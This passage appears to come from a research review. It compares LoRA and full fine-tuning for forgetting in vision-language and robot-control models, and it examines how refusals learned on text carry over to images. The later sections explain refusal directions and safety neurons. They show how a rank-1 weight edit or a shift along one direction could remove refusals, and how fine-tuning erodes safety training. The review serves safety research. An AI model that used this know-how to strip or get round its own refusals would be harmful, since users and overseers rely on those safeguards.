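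Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on either ScienceQA or COCO captions, then averaged its scores on four other sets of visual questions. ScienceQA is scored by accuracy and COCO captions by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions.

| Method | LoRA rank | ScienceQA | Other tests after ScienceQA | Captions | Other tests after captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | – | 70.2 | 61.1 | 40.3 | 61.1 |
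| LoRA | 32 | 87.6 | 60.1 | 128.5 | 53.8 |
| LoRA | 64 | 88.5 | 55.7 | 128.1 | 49.4 |
| LoRA with LLaVAFlow | 64 | 89.5 | 58.1 | 129.3 | 51.7 |
| LLaVA-KD | 64 | 88.6 | 60.2 | 126.0 | 59.6 |
| LoRASculpt | 64 | 85.4 | 52.8 | 129.1 | 60.7 |

Doubling the rank of plain LoRA increased forgetting on both tasks and brought little or no extra learning. The learning rate was the same at both ranks, so the larger adapters may also have taken larger steps.

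LLaVAFlow recovered nearly half of what rank-64 LoRA lost after ScienceQA, but only a fifth of the loss after captioning. LLaVA-KD, an older method that trains one model to imitate another's responses to images and text, preserved more in both cases but somewhat lowered the caption score. Preserving relations with the original model seems to help, but these results don't show that the particular relations in LLaVAFlow are the most important.

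Forgetting was also uneven across the four tests. After rank-32 LoRA training on captions, accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, fell from 58.2% to 43.9%. On OCRVQA, which also requires reading, it fell only from 66.2% to 66.0%. The model evidently kept its general ability to read, and some of the lost accuracy may have come from a change in how it answered.

### Pruning the adapter

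LoRASculpt prunes the adapter during training, setting some of its entries to zero so that it changes fewer of the pretrained weights. It also discourages changes that conflict with the pretrained weights.

LoRASculpt removed almost all of the forgetting caused by training on captions and slightly improved the caption score. At rank 64, the average on the other tests was 60.7 with LoRASculpt and 49.4 with plain LoRA. Much of what plain LoRA changed was therefore unnecessary for captioning and harmful to other abilities.

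After training on ScienceQA, however, LoRASculpt learned less than plain LoRA and forgot more. Much of the forgetting was on OCRVQA, where the score fell from 66.2% to 50.0%. The method's settings may have suited captioning better than ScienceQA. Adding LLaVAFlow's loss raised the average on the other tests from 52.8 to 60.7, close to the pretrained score. This suggests that pruning and preserving the original relations can work well together.

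DARE drops part of the fine-tuning update after training and scales up the rest. At rank 64, the model scored 54.1 on the other tests after fine-tuning on ScienceQA and 45.6 after fine-tuning on captions, both lower than with plain LoRA. Whether pruning helps seems to depend on which changes it removes and whether the model can adjust to their removal during training.

### Damage to the projector

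Yuan and colleagues trained the projector in full alongside the LoRA adapters, as many developers do. Some of the forgetting in their LoRA runs could therefore come from the projector, which has no rank limit.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Dominance of Text Space*, argue that the projector deserves particular care. On their account, the language model's text representations form a fairly rigid structure, and the projector fits visual features into it. Training on a narrow visual task may distort that fit even when the language model changes little. They restrict the projector so that it preserves the geometry of the text embeddings. They report that this reduced mentions of objects that weren't in the image and preserved language abilities better than standard fine-tuning did. Text-only questions never pass through the projector, so any benefit on those must come from smaller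 or different changes to the language model.

Training only the projector had mixed effects across experiments. Zhai and colleagues found that one pass on CIFAR-10 cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 57.0% to 20.5%. Li and colleagues found that projector training on ImageNet changed the scores on new images by less than one point. Their LoRA run on ImageNet kept the projector frozen, so the adapters alone caused its loss of 2.97 points.

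## Full fine-tuning and adapters compared on robot control models

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model fine-tuned to control a robot. It outputs motor commands, such as how far to move the gripper along each axis, instead of words. Nothing in pretraining resembles these commands, so training on them is an extreme case of objective mismatch. LoRA usually preserved more of what these models learned in pretraining than full fine-tuning did, but the clearest comparisons used the same learning rate for both methods. LoRA also caused severe forgetting in some conditions.

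Models commonly produce the commands in one of two ways. One divides each movement into small steps and assigns each step to a token that the language model rarely uses. The other adds an action head, a new network that turns the model's internal features into continuous movements. The head starts with random weights, so it could distort the features in the same way as a random classifier.

*VLA-GSE* (2026) cites a case in which training on robot data alone cut Qwen3-VL's score on POPE from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, but it may still have been able to recognise the objects.

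### LoRA as preparation for robot training

In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods as preparation for robot training. They first trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 800,000 visual questions useful to a robot, using either full fine-tuning or rank-16 LoRA. They then added an action head and trained every version on the same robot demonstrations with the same recipe.

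In the table below, the question score is a grade from 0 to 10 on new questions like those in the first stage. MMBench, like MMStar, tests general visual understanding. Lin and colleagues ran both tests before the robot training. The last two columns give success rates in simulation on long tabletop tasks (LIBERO-10) and with a two-armed humanoid (RoboCasa).

| First stage | Question score | MMBench | MMStar | LIBERO-10 | RoboCasa |
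|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.2 | 62.4 | 92.4% | 49.5% |
| Locating objects, LoRA | 5.6 | 84.6 | 62.4 | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| Locating objects, full | 6.8 | 68.2 | 42.1 | 90.5% | 45.0% |
| First-person views, LoRA | 5.1 | 81.7 | 62.7 | 95.3% | 49.9% |
| First-person views, full | 7.2 | 68.5 | 40.3 | 89.7% | 43.5% |

Full fine-tuning improved the model's answers to the questions more than LoRA did, but left it worse at everything else, including robot control. LoRA also gave a better starting point than full fine-tuning with two other base models, Qwen3-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-3B, though its benefit over skipping the first stage shrank or disappeared.

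However, both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, five times the rate at which full fine-tuning on ImageNet badly damaged Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In that experiment, cutting the rate tenfold removed nearly all the damage, so full fine-tuning might have done much better here with a lower learning rate. The LoRA runs also trained the last quarter of the vision encoder's layers in full, so they don't show the effect of low-rank updates alone.

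An experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that the size of the update matters. They multiplied the finished LoRA update by different factors before the robot training. Success on LIBERO-10 was 92.4% with no update, 94.6% with half the update, 95.6% with all of it and 92.7% with double. Doubling an update doesn't change its rank, so low rank alone wasn't enough to keep the model a good starting point for robot training.

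LoRA's advantage was also less consistent when the first stage used robot data, at a lower learning rate of 0.00002. With robot data alone, later success on RoboCasa was 54.0% for rank-64 LoRA and 52.0% for full fine-tuning. When the researchers mixed in visual questions, full fine-tuning did slightly better, with 53.2% against 52.4% for LoRA. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of data competed for the adapter's limited capacity. Lowering the rank to 16 reduced success to 51.5%, which fits this explanation. The best result, 55.2%, came from using LoRA to train on the questions first and then on the robot data.

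### Reinforcement learning and uneven change across layers

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in *Simple Recipe Works*. They started from OpenVLA-OFT, a controller with 7 billion weights that already succeeded on 56.9% of attempts at five simulated tasks, all involving putting a bowl on a plate. They trained it on the five tasks in sequence with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when it succeeded. They measured forgetting as Pandey did with BERT, but in percentage points of success rate.

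With rank-32 LoRA, the model forgot almost nothing, and its average success rate rose to 81.2%. Its success rate on five similar tasks it never trained on also rose, from 51.5% to 57.1%. With full fine-tuning, the average fell to 7.3%, and the success rate on the untrained tasks fell to zero.

To test whether low rank was the reason, Hu and colleagues raised the adapter's rank to 512 and measured the effective rank of each layer's update, which reflects how evenly its singular values are spread. They also report the update's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, as a measure of its size.

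| Training | Effective rank, mean over layers | Effective rank, standard deviation | Nuclear norm | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Full | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

The second and third rows have similar average ranks but very different amounts of forgetting. They also differ in how much the rank varies between layers. Ranks can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some layers had very high ranks while most were well below average. For example, if three-quarters of the layers had an effective rank of 60 and the rest 1,120, the mean would be 325 and the standard deviation 459. Hu and colleagues propose that full fine-tuning overwrote old knowledge in a few heavily changed layers. An adapter of rank 512 can't do this to the same extent, because no layer's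 update can exceed rank 512.

This explanation is plausible, but both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, and the fully fine-tuned model's updates were about ten times as large. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of uneven change from those of too much change. The fully fine-tuned model also seems to have collapsed rather than learned new tasks at the expense of old ones, since its success rate ended far below where it started. A full fine-tuning run that used smaller steps and learned the new tasks would be a better test of what the method makes a model forget.

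LoRA alone wasn't enough to prevent forgetting either. When Hu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on 432 demonstrations, forgetting rose to 78.7 points. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's smaller KL divergence from the original model. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another study of reinforcement learning, also reports results consistent with LoRA reducing forgetting in robot models.

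### LoRA applied too late

Most robot developers start with a controller that has already gone through large-scale robot training, rather than a plain vision-language model, and fine-tune it for their own robot. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* that LoRA helped only a little in this final fine-tuning step.

They designed a test in which a simulated arm has to pick up a cube and put it on one of three printed emojis, named in the instruction. Emojis are common on the internet but rare in robot data, so a controller that recognises new ones must have kept that knowledge from its original pretraining. The success rate is the product of two parts:

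overall success = execution × recognition

Execution is the share of trials in which the cube lands on any card, and recognition is the share of those trials in which it lands on the right card. An arm that always places the cube on one of three cards, chosen at random, has an execution rate of 100% and recognition and overall success rates of 33%.

The controller was built on PaliGemma, which could identify 89% of the test emojis before robot training. Zhang and colleagues trained the controller on 913,000 robot recordings, then fine-tuned it on 500 recordings of the emoji task. It handled the cube well but often chose the wrong card. Using LoRA for the fine-tuning improved recognition only slightly. In a simpler version of the task on a real robot, the ordinary controller touched a card in all 30 trials but the right one in only 11, about as many as guessing would give.

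This is probably because the first round of training had already done the damage. When Zhang and colleagues used LoRA in both rounds, recognition exceeded 90%, but the model then needed 20,000 fine-tuning steps to learn a simple pick-and-place movement, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for the ordinary controller. They doubt this approach would work for more complex skills.

### Writing actions in words

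Changing the data can also reduce the mismatch. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, rewrote robot recordings as text, using Gemini 2.5 to divide each recording into steps and describe each step at three levels: a subtask ("move to object"), a rough plan ("move primarily downward and slightly right"), and the movements themselves, as distances written in ordinary digits. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma-3-12B assigned these written actions a much higher probability than the same actions encoded as rarely used tokens.

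Hancock and colleagues argue that LoRA can preserve a model's knowledge only if the new data are close to what the model already represents. They fine-tuned Gemma on the rewritten recordings with LoRA alone. For comparison, they trained a second version in the same way but replaced the ten digits in the actions with Gemma's ten least likely tokens. In the table, the first two tests cover general visual understanding and the last two cover reading.

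| Model | MMMU | MMStar | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.0 | 46.3 | 68.9 | 80.6 |
| LoRA, actions in ordinary digits | 42.7 | 48.0 | 64.9 | 78.4 |
| LoRA, actions in rare tokens | 45.9 | 45.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 |

The version with rare tokens kept its visual abilities about equally well, so ordinary digits weren't needed to preserve them. Hancock and colleagues conclude that LoRA was mainly responsible for preventing forgetting. But both versions still had subtasks and plans in ordinary words, so the mismatch was mild. They also compared their models with OpenVLA, which scored zero on MMStar, TextVQA and DocVQA. OpenVLA has a different base model and training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from LoRA.

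The wording did affect control. In one task, a real robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data. The version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials, compared with 30% for the version with rare tokens. The digit version also did better when instructions were in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. A model can therefore retain knowledge well enough to answer questions but fail to use it when choosing actions.

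Writing actions in words has practical drawbacks. Generating one set of actions typically took 6.1 seconds, and the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it. On the two simplest tasks, which resembled the training data, OpenVLA did best.

### Limits on drift, module by module

Full fine-tuning can also preserve more if the developer limits how far each part of the model moves. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, began by freezing different parts of MiniVLA-OFT, a small controller. It has two vision encoders: DINOv2, which captures shape and depth, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. These are the average success rates in simulation:

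| Training | Familiar tasks | Changed scenes and objects |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| DINOv2 frozen | 30.5% | 33.6% |
| SigLIP frozen | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| Both vision encoders frozen | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Language model frozen | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| MAPS | 30.0% | 35.8% |

The language model had to change for the robot to work at all, while the vision encoders did better with less freedom. MAPS turns this into a gradual limit. It orders the model's n layers from DINOv2 through SigLIP to the end of the language model, and gives layer k a strength of

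λₖ = λₘₐₓ (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

MAPS applies its full limit to the first layer and none to the last. After an ordinary training step, it pulls a layer back towards its pretrained weights only when the gradient indicates that moving back would also lower the loss. Suppose a layer was at distance 10 from its pretrained weights and the step takes it to 12. MAPS returns it to 10 with λ = 1, returns it to 11 with λ = 0.5, and leaves it at 12 with λ = 0.

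Applying the same limit to every layer raised success in changed scenes only to 13.6%, so treating parts of the model differently helped. Yet freezing only DINOv2 achieved most of the gain from MAPS. MAPS helped less on LIBERO tasks outside the training set, where it raised the larger OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 5.0% to 5.5%. On a real robot, it raised MiniVLA-OFT's success rate with changed objects from 22.5% to 52.5%, though with only ten trials per task.

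Stricter protection of pretrained knowledge can prevent the model from learning to act. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes two stricter methods. One stops the action head's gradients from reaching the vision-language model, which learns from action tokens instead. The other freezes the vision-language model and trains only the action head, which preserves all the pretrained knowledge but lowers task performance. When Lin and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL, the success rate on LIBERO-10 was 1.0% with a small action head and 43.8% with a larger one, compared with about 92% for both when the whole model could adapt.

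### Lost or only disconnected?

When a controller fails at something it used to do, the knowledge may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there without affecting the output. If it is still there, a small adjustment should restore the ability. Otherwise the controller has to learn it again from the beginning.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, measured how quickly controllers relearned old tasks. They trained π0, a controller built on PaliGemma, on a sequence of simulated tasks, keeping only 0.2% of the data from earlier ones. Performance on those earlier tasks fell sharply. They then took the vision-language part of the model as it was after the next task and retrained on the old task with all its data. π0 regained its best earlier performance in 6% to 11% of the original number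 of steps, while a small controller without pretraining needed 33% to 187%.

Fast relearning suggests that much of the knowledge had survived, but it could also mean that π0 had become quicker at learning any task of this kind. Ruling that out would require measuring how fast the same model learns a similar but new task. However, π0 had usually practised on several similar tasks before it first learned the old one, which weakens this objection.

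The researchers also swapped parts between versions of the model. Performance on the old task fell more when they combined the newer vision-language part with the older action head than when they combined the older vision-language part with the newer head. They suggest that the features had changed so that the old head could no longer use them, much as rotated image embeddings no longer match their captions.

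These models resist forgetting only when their later training includes some old data. On one set of tasks, π0's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points when it trained without old data. When about 20% of the old data was available for reuse, there was no forgetting.

These experiments concern robot skills learned during fine-tuning, and abilities from pretraining may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues' emoji test offers some evidence that these pretrained abilities can become disconnected too. Training the controller to name emojis in ordinary pictures alongside its robot training didn't help it choose the right card, but training it to name printed emojis on the table did. The controller apparently needed to connect what it had learned about emojis with the scenes where it had to act.

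Other evidence points to a real loss of what the model learned in pretraining. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which robot training left OpenVLA's DINOv2 encoder able to produce only blurred, nearly uniform depth maps. If the encoder no longer passes on fine detail about depth, later layers can't recover it from the encoder's output.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) restores visual and language abilities by merging weights after robot training, without further training. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge had survived in the controller, since merging can bring it back from the original model. Relearning tests could show this. Running them after both full fine-tuning and LoRA would show whether adapters leave more knowledge in the weights or only keep it better connected to the output.

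## How refusals learned on text carry over to images

The ability to refuse, like a robot skill, can remain in a model's weights without showing in its behavior. Most vision-language models learned to refuse mainly from text, so their refusals extend to a harmful picture only if the language model represents the picture much as it would represent a description of the same thing. Safety on images therefore depends on this cross-modal structure, and it can fail because the refusals never extended to images or because later training removed them.

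As a simplified example, suppose a language model refuses a request when the vector h at some layer has a score d·h above 2, where d is a fixed direction. A harmful text request scores 3, and a harmless one scores 1. Adding a picture changes the vector to h + m, so the score changes by d·m. If d·m is −1.5, the harmful request scores 1.5 and the model answers it. If d·m is +1.5, the harmless request scores 2.5 and the model refuses it. Only the part of m along d affects the score, so an image's vector can be far from that of its matching text without affecting refusals.

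### Image states in the layers that trigger refusal

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of things such as weapons, alcohol and blood, and captioned each one with a vision-language model. They then asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the image or the caption. The table shows how often the models avoided a toxic answer when the subject was a gun.

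| Model | Caption, original language model | Caption, vision-language model | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.5% | 51.9% | 2.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5% | 39.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4% | 86.9% | 5.7% |

The refusals had never carried over to images. The models had not forgotten them, since visual training had barely changed the refusals on text. The test is a crude measure of safety, because describing a photograph of a knife or a glass of wine is often harmless, but it treats captions and images alike.

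Xu and colleagues looked for where refusals begin by using the logit lens to identify the first layer at which a word such as "sorry" gained probability faster than any other word. Hiding the harmful words from the model in the layers found this way reduced refusals more than hiding them in other layers. In the same layers, the average vectors of images and their captions had a low cosine similarity.

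They then added the caption's average vector to the vector at every image position. Refusals of harmful images rose, most of all when the researchers did this in the trigger layers. These layers can therefore produce a refusal for an image given the right signal. But the signal came from the caption, so the experiment doesn't show that the image vectors contained it in any form.

Xu and colleagues also trained a model with an extra loss that pulled each image's vectors towards those of its caption. Without any safety training on images, the model avoided a toxic answer for 30.8% of gun images. It received a related text with each image, which may have helped, but even without that text it did better than LLaVA-1.5.

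### Whether images make requests look safer

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied the direction of the shift. They prepared safe and unsafe requests in two versions, one with an image and one with a caption in its place. They then trained linear classifiers to tell safe from unsafe requests, using the model's vector at the last position of the input. These are approximate accuracies in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B:

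| Classifier trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 90% |
| Text | Images | 60% |
| Images | Images | 65% |

The text-trained classifier labelled about 70% of the unsafe image requests and 95% of the safe ones as safe. The shift towards "safe" also predicted whether the model would answer a harmful request. The cosine between the change caused by the image and the "safe" direction was above 0.7 for requests the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused.

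Images seem to blur the difference between safe and unsafe requests as well as shift the vectors, at least for a linear classifier. If images only moved every vector by the same amount, a classifier trained on images could move its threshold and get back to 90%, but its accuracy is 65% (last row of the table).

Zou and colleagues corrected the shift while the model was running. Let x be the vector for the image version, x₀ the vector for the caption version, and s the direction from unsafe to safe text. The corrected vector is

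x′ = x − [ (x − x₀)·s / ‖s‖² ] s

Taking the dot product with s gives x′·s = x₀·s, so the correction replaces the image's safety score with the caption's. On the kind of image that drew harmful answers most often in the main test, LLaVA-1.5-7B's compliance fell from 70.5% to 43.6%, while its result on a general visual test hardly changed. The drop is good evidence that the safety score affects refusals, but here too the missing signal came from a caption.

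Newer models don't all shift in the same direction. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) examined Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5 in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images lay towards refusal. After the researchers subtracted the average vector for plain images of random colours, unsafe images still lay towards refusal, but safe ones lay towards acceptance.

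Subtracting the same vector from every image can't change the difference between two images' scores along d, so the image vectors must already have contained the safety information, hidden by a common offset. Because no caption supplied the answer, this correction is better evidence that a refusal direction learned from text can apply to images than the two earlier corrections were.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect on behaviour in 17 models. They tested some with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones is z(H) − z(F), and its overall readiness to refuse is ½(z(H) + z(F)).

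A blank image clearly changed readiness to refuse in 17 settings, raising it in 10 and lowering it in 7. In Qwen3-VL-2B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, and refusals of harmful ones rose from 90.1% to 96.8%. The model's readiness to refuse rose from 0.52 to 1.25, while its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones fell from 1.53 to 1.19.

Zong and colleagues released two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with their safety dataset. One refused fewer harmful requests with a blank image (29.3%, down from 61.8%), and the other refused more. Whether refusals rise or fall therefore depends on how a model was trained as well as on its architecture.

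### Few neurons for text, no clear counterpart for images

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for the individual neurons behind refusals in ten models. A neuron here is a single number that a layer computes. Their search had four steps:

1. Use linear classifiers to reduce about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 whose values differ between refused and answered requests.
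2. Replace each candidate's value with its average on safe requests, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to begin a refusal.
3. Keep the neurons whose effect clearly exceeds that of 300 control neurons.
4. Silence those neurons and repeat the search, for three rounds in all, because other neurons can take over their role.

Li and colleagues looked for text safety neurons using ordinary harmful requests. For visual safety neurons, they paired 2,417 harmful pictures with the same neutral question, so that any refusal had to be a response to the picture. They found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total, but only 0 to 9 visual ones. Gemma-4-31B had no visual safety neurons by this test, even though it refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures.

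Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful text requests by an average of 43 percentage points. It also lowered refusals of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question by 20 points, so refusals of images partly depend on the same neurons as refusals of text. Silencing the visual neurons had no consistent effect. Some of the text neurons may control the standard wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse, and this varied between models.

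Li and colleagues also removed whole directions from the models' vectors, choosing those that best separated harmful from safe inputs. They conclude that text safety occupies about 5 directions and visual safety at least 50. The table shows the percentage-point change in refusals for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
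| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The comparison with random directions weakens the conclusion about images. Removing one chosen direction lowered refusals by 25 points more than removing a random one, and removing 50 lowered them by only 28 points more than removing 50 random ones. Most of the specific effect in this model therefore came from a single direction. For text, refusals hardly fell, so text safety can't depend on five directions alone. Li and colleagues could measure the visual side in only four models. The neuron counts are firmer evidence that text and visual safety have different structures, and the contrast also appeared in models that their developers describe as multimodal from the start.

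Li and colleagues also conclude that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request. Zhang and colleagues dispute this, but the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Li and colleagues chose harmful requests that models nearly always refuse as text, so adding an image could hardly increase refusals. Zhang and colleagues also used harmless requests, where refusals could rise, and found that an ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect as a blank image. Adding an image can thus change how readily a model refuses, even if what the image shows often matters less than the words.

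### Refusals that never transferred and refusals that were forgotten

The models in Xu and colleagues' study kept their text refusals through visual training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, found both failures in one model. They gave two language models LLaVA's visual training, with unsafe examples filtered out of the data, and tried several kinds of safety training. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses.

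| Model | Text requests | Image requests |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, before visual training | 10.4% | – |
| After visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Image safety examples mixed into visual training | 44.8% | 3.1% |
| Image safety examples after visual training | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Tulu-2, after visual training | 64.7% | 95.4% |
| Then safety training on text alone | 40.9% | 90.8% |
| Or safety training on images and text | 19.5% | 14.0% |

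The rise from 10.4% to 54.4% is forgetting, because the model had refused such requests before. The 96.2% on images isn't forgetting in the same sense, because LLaMA-2 Chat could not accept images before this training.

The two failures also responded to different remedies. Safety training on text alone helped considerably with text but little with images. Mixing image safety examples into visual training helped considerably with images but little with text. Adding image safety training after visual training fixed both failures, but the model then refused 73.2% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

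Lee and colleagues also froze layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to refusals, during visual training. Harmful responses fell from 58.6% to 41.3% on text but only from 97.3% to 91.5% on images. The baseline figures differ from those in the main results, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The pattern still makes sense, because freezing layers can only preserve existing refusals, not extend them to images.

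The failure on images may not require any change to the language model. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) found that image and text vectors were already separated after the first training stage, when only the projector changes. Across a handful of models, the distance between them had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate of harmful responses after the second stage. Penalising this distance during the first stage lowered that rate by up to 16.3%, which suggests that the distance helps cause the failure.

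Training on text can sometimes carry over to images, however. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained vision-language models on text to unlearn harmful answers, and compliance fell below 8% both for text requests and for requests with images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* found weaker transfer in the opposite direction, where LLaVA still complied with 13.9% of harmful text requests after unlearning from images. The transfer from text to images was also fragile, as 58% to 69% of the suppressed harmful behaviour returned in a different visual test. It is unclear why unlearning carried over so much better than Lee and colleagues' text-only safety training.

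### Which updates could do harm

These results suggest where fine-tuning could damage refusals, though the predictions below are inferences that none of these studies tested directly.

Training only the projector or the vision encoder leaves refusals of text-only requests unchanged. In the simplified model, such training changes m but not d or the threshold. It could therefore weaken or strengthen refusals of images while every text-only safety test gives the same result. Many LoRA runs train the projector in full, so a low rank in the language model would not protect against this change in image refusals.

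Training the language model can change d and the threshold, which would directly affect refusals of harmful text. It would probably also affect refusals of harmful images in models that already refuse them, since silencing text neurons reduced both kinds of refusal. A model that never refused harmful images has little image refusal to lose, so an unchanged score on images would not show whether fine-tuning had been safe.

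A limit on rank seems unlikely to protect text refusals. If d has length 1, removing it from the output of a weight matrix W gives

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

This change has rank 1, so even the smallest adapter could make it. Many of the text safety neurons are in MLP layers, where each corresponds to one row of a weight matrix. A rank-8 adapter could rewrite any eight of those rows independently in every matrix it covers. Whether training produces such changes depends on the data and the loss.

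If visual safety is spread over many directions, a small adapter would have more trouble erasing all of it. But it could still stop the model from refusing images by shifting all their representations along a single direction, d.

Safety tests before and after fine-tuning need both text and images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma 3 on harmful image data with rank-8 LoRA. The model's misbehaviour score, out of 100, was then 39.12 on questions with images and 1.19 on text alone.

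## Whether adapters preserve safety training better

Adapters do not reliably preserve refusals better than full fine-tuning. Which method does better seems to depend on the training data, as four direct comparisons show:

| Model | Reads images | Training data | Safer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | Visual instructions with a few harmful examples | Full fine-tuning |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | No | Harmless instructions | LoRA |
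| Qwen2.5-32B | No | Code with hidden security flaws | Full fine-tuning |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | Openly harmful medical advice | Little difference |

LLaVA is the only one of these models that reads images, and the researchers used only text to compare the two methods on it. No study described here compares the methods on harmful images, which many vision-language models never learned to refuse.

### Harmful examples in LLaVA's training data

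Zong and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the language model it is built on. One of their tests, AdvBench, consists of harmful instructions. Another, XSTest, mixes 200 unsafe questions with 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of a list of standard refusal phrases. These are the shares of requests that the 7-billion-parameter models answered:

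| Model | AdvBench | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before visual training | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA, full | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 10.6% | 31.0% | 88.0% |
| LLaVA, full, cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| LLaVA, LoRA, cleaned data | 6.0% | 21.5% | 88.0% |

LoRA damaged safety training more than full fine-tuning did when the models were trained on LLaVA's original data. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more effectively from small amounts of data, so it more easily picked up the few harmful examples in that dataset. To test this, they removed the 247 examples that a classifier had flagged as harmful and trained the models again.

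If they are right, cleaning the data should help LoRA more than full fine-tuning. It did in all six of their comparisons, which covered two model sizes and three tests. The gap between the methods should also close, and it mostly did. The exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on XSTest's unsafe questions, where LoRA's disadvantage shrank only from 4.5 points to 4.0. Four points on this test is eight questions, so the exception may not mean much.

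LoRA was more sensitive to the flagged examples in the experiment, but low rank may not have been the reason, because an adapter that takes larger steps would also learn more from a rare example.

Harmful examples also explain only part of the damage. With the cleaned data, both versions of LLaVA still answered more than twice as many unsafe questions as Vicuna. They also answered more of the safe questions, which suggests that visual training had made the model more likely to answer any question. The two measures that Zhang and colleagues used for blank images support this. The ability to tell unsafe questions from safe ones works out at 1.95 for Vicuna and 1.98 for the fully fine-tuned LLaVA, while readiness to refuse fell from 0.33 to −0.36. LoRA lowered readiness to refuse by about as much, and its ability score was somewhat lower, at 1.67. That difference is probably noise, because LoRA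 had the higher ability score on the cleaned data.

### Harmless data and full fine-tuning

A much larger study of language models found the opposite order. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions to test. They fully fine-tuned two of the eight on three sets of general or coding instructions. The table shows how often those two complied with harmful requests, with the range across the three datasets and the three runs on each.

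| Model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 40.6–70.8% |

Each run used only 1,600 examples. LoRA's learning rate was ten times that of full fine-tuning, about the usual ratio for a fair comparison. But the rank-16 adapters covered only the attention matrices, and adapters placed there tend to learn less. Full fine-tuning may therefore have weakened refusals more than LoRA did simply because it trained the models further.

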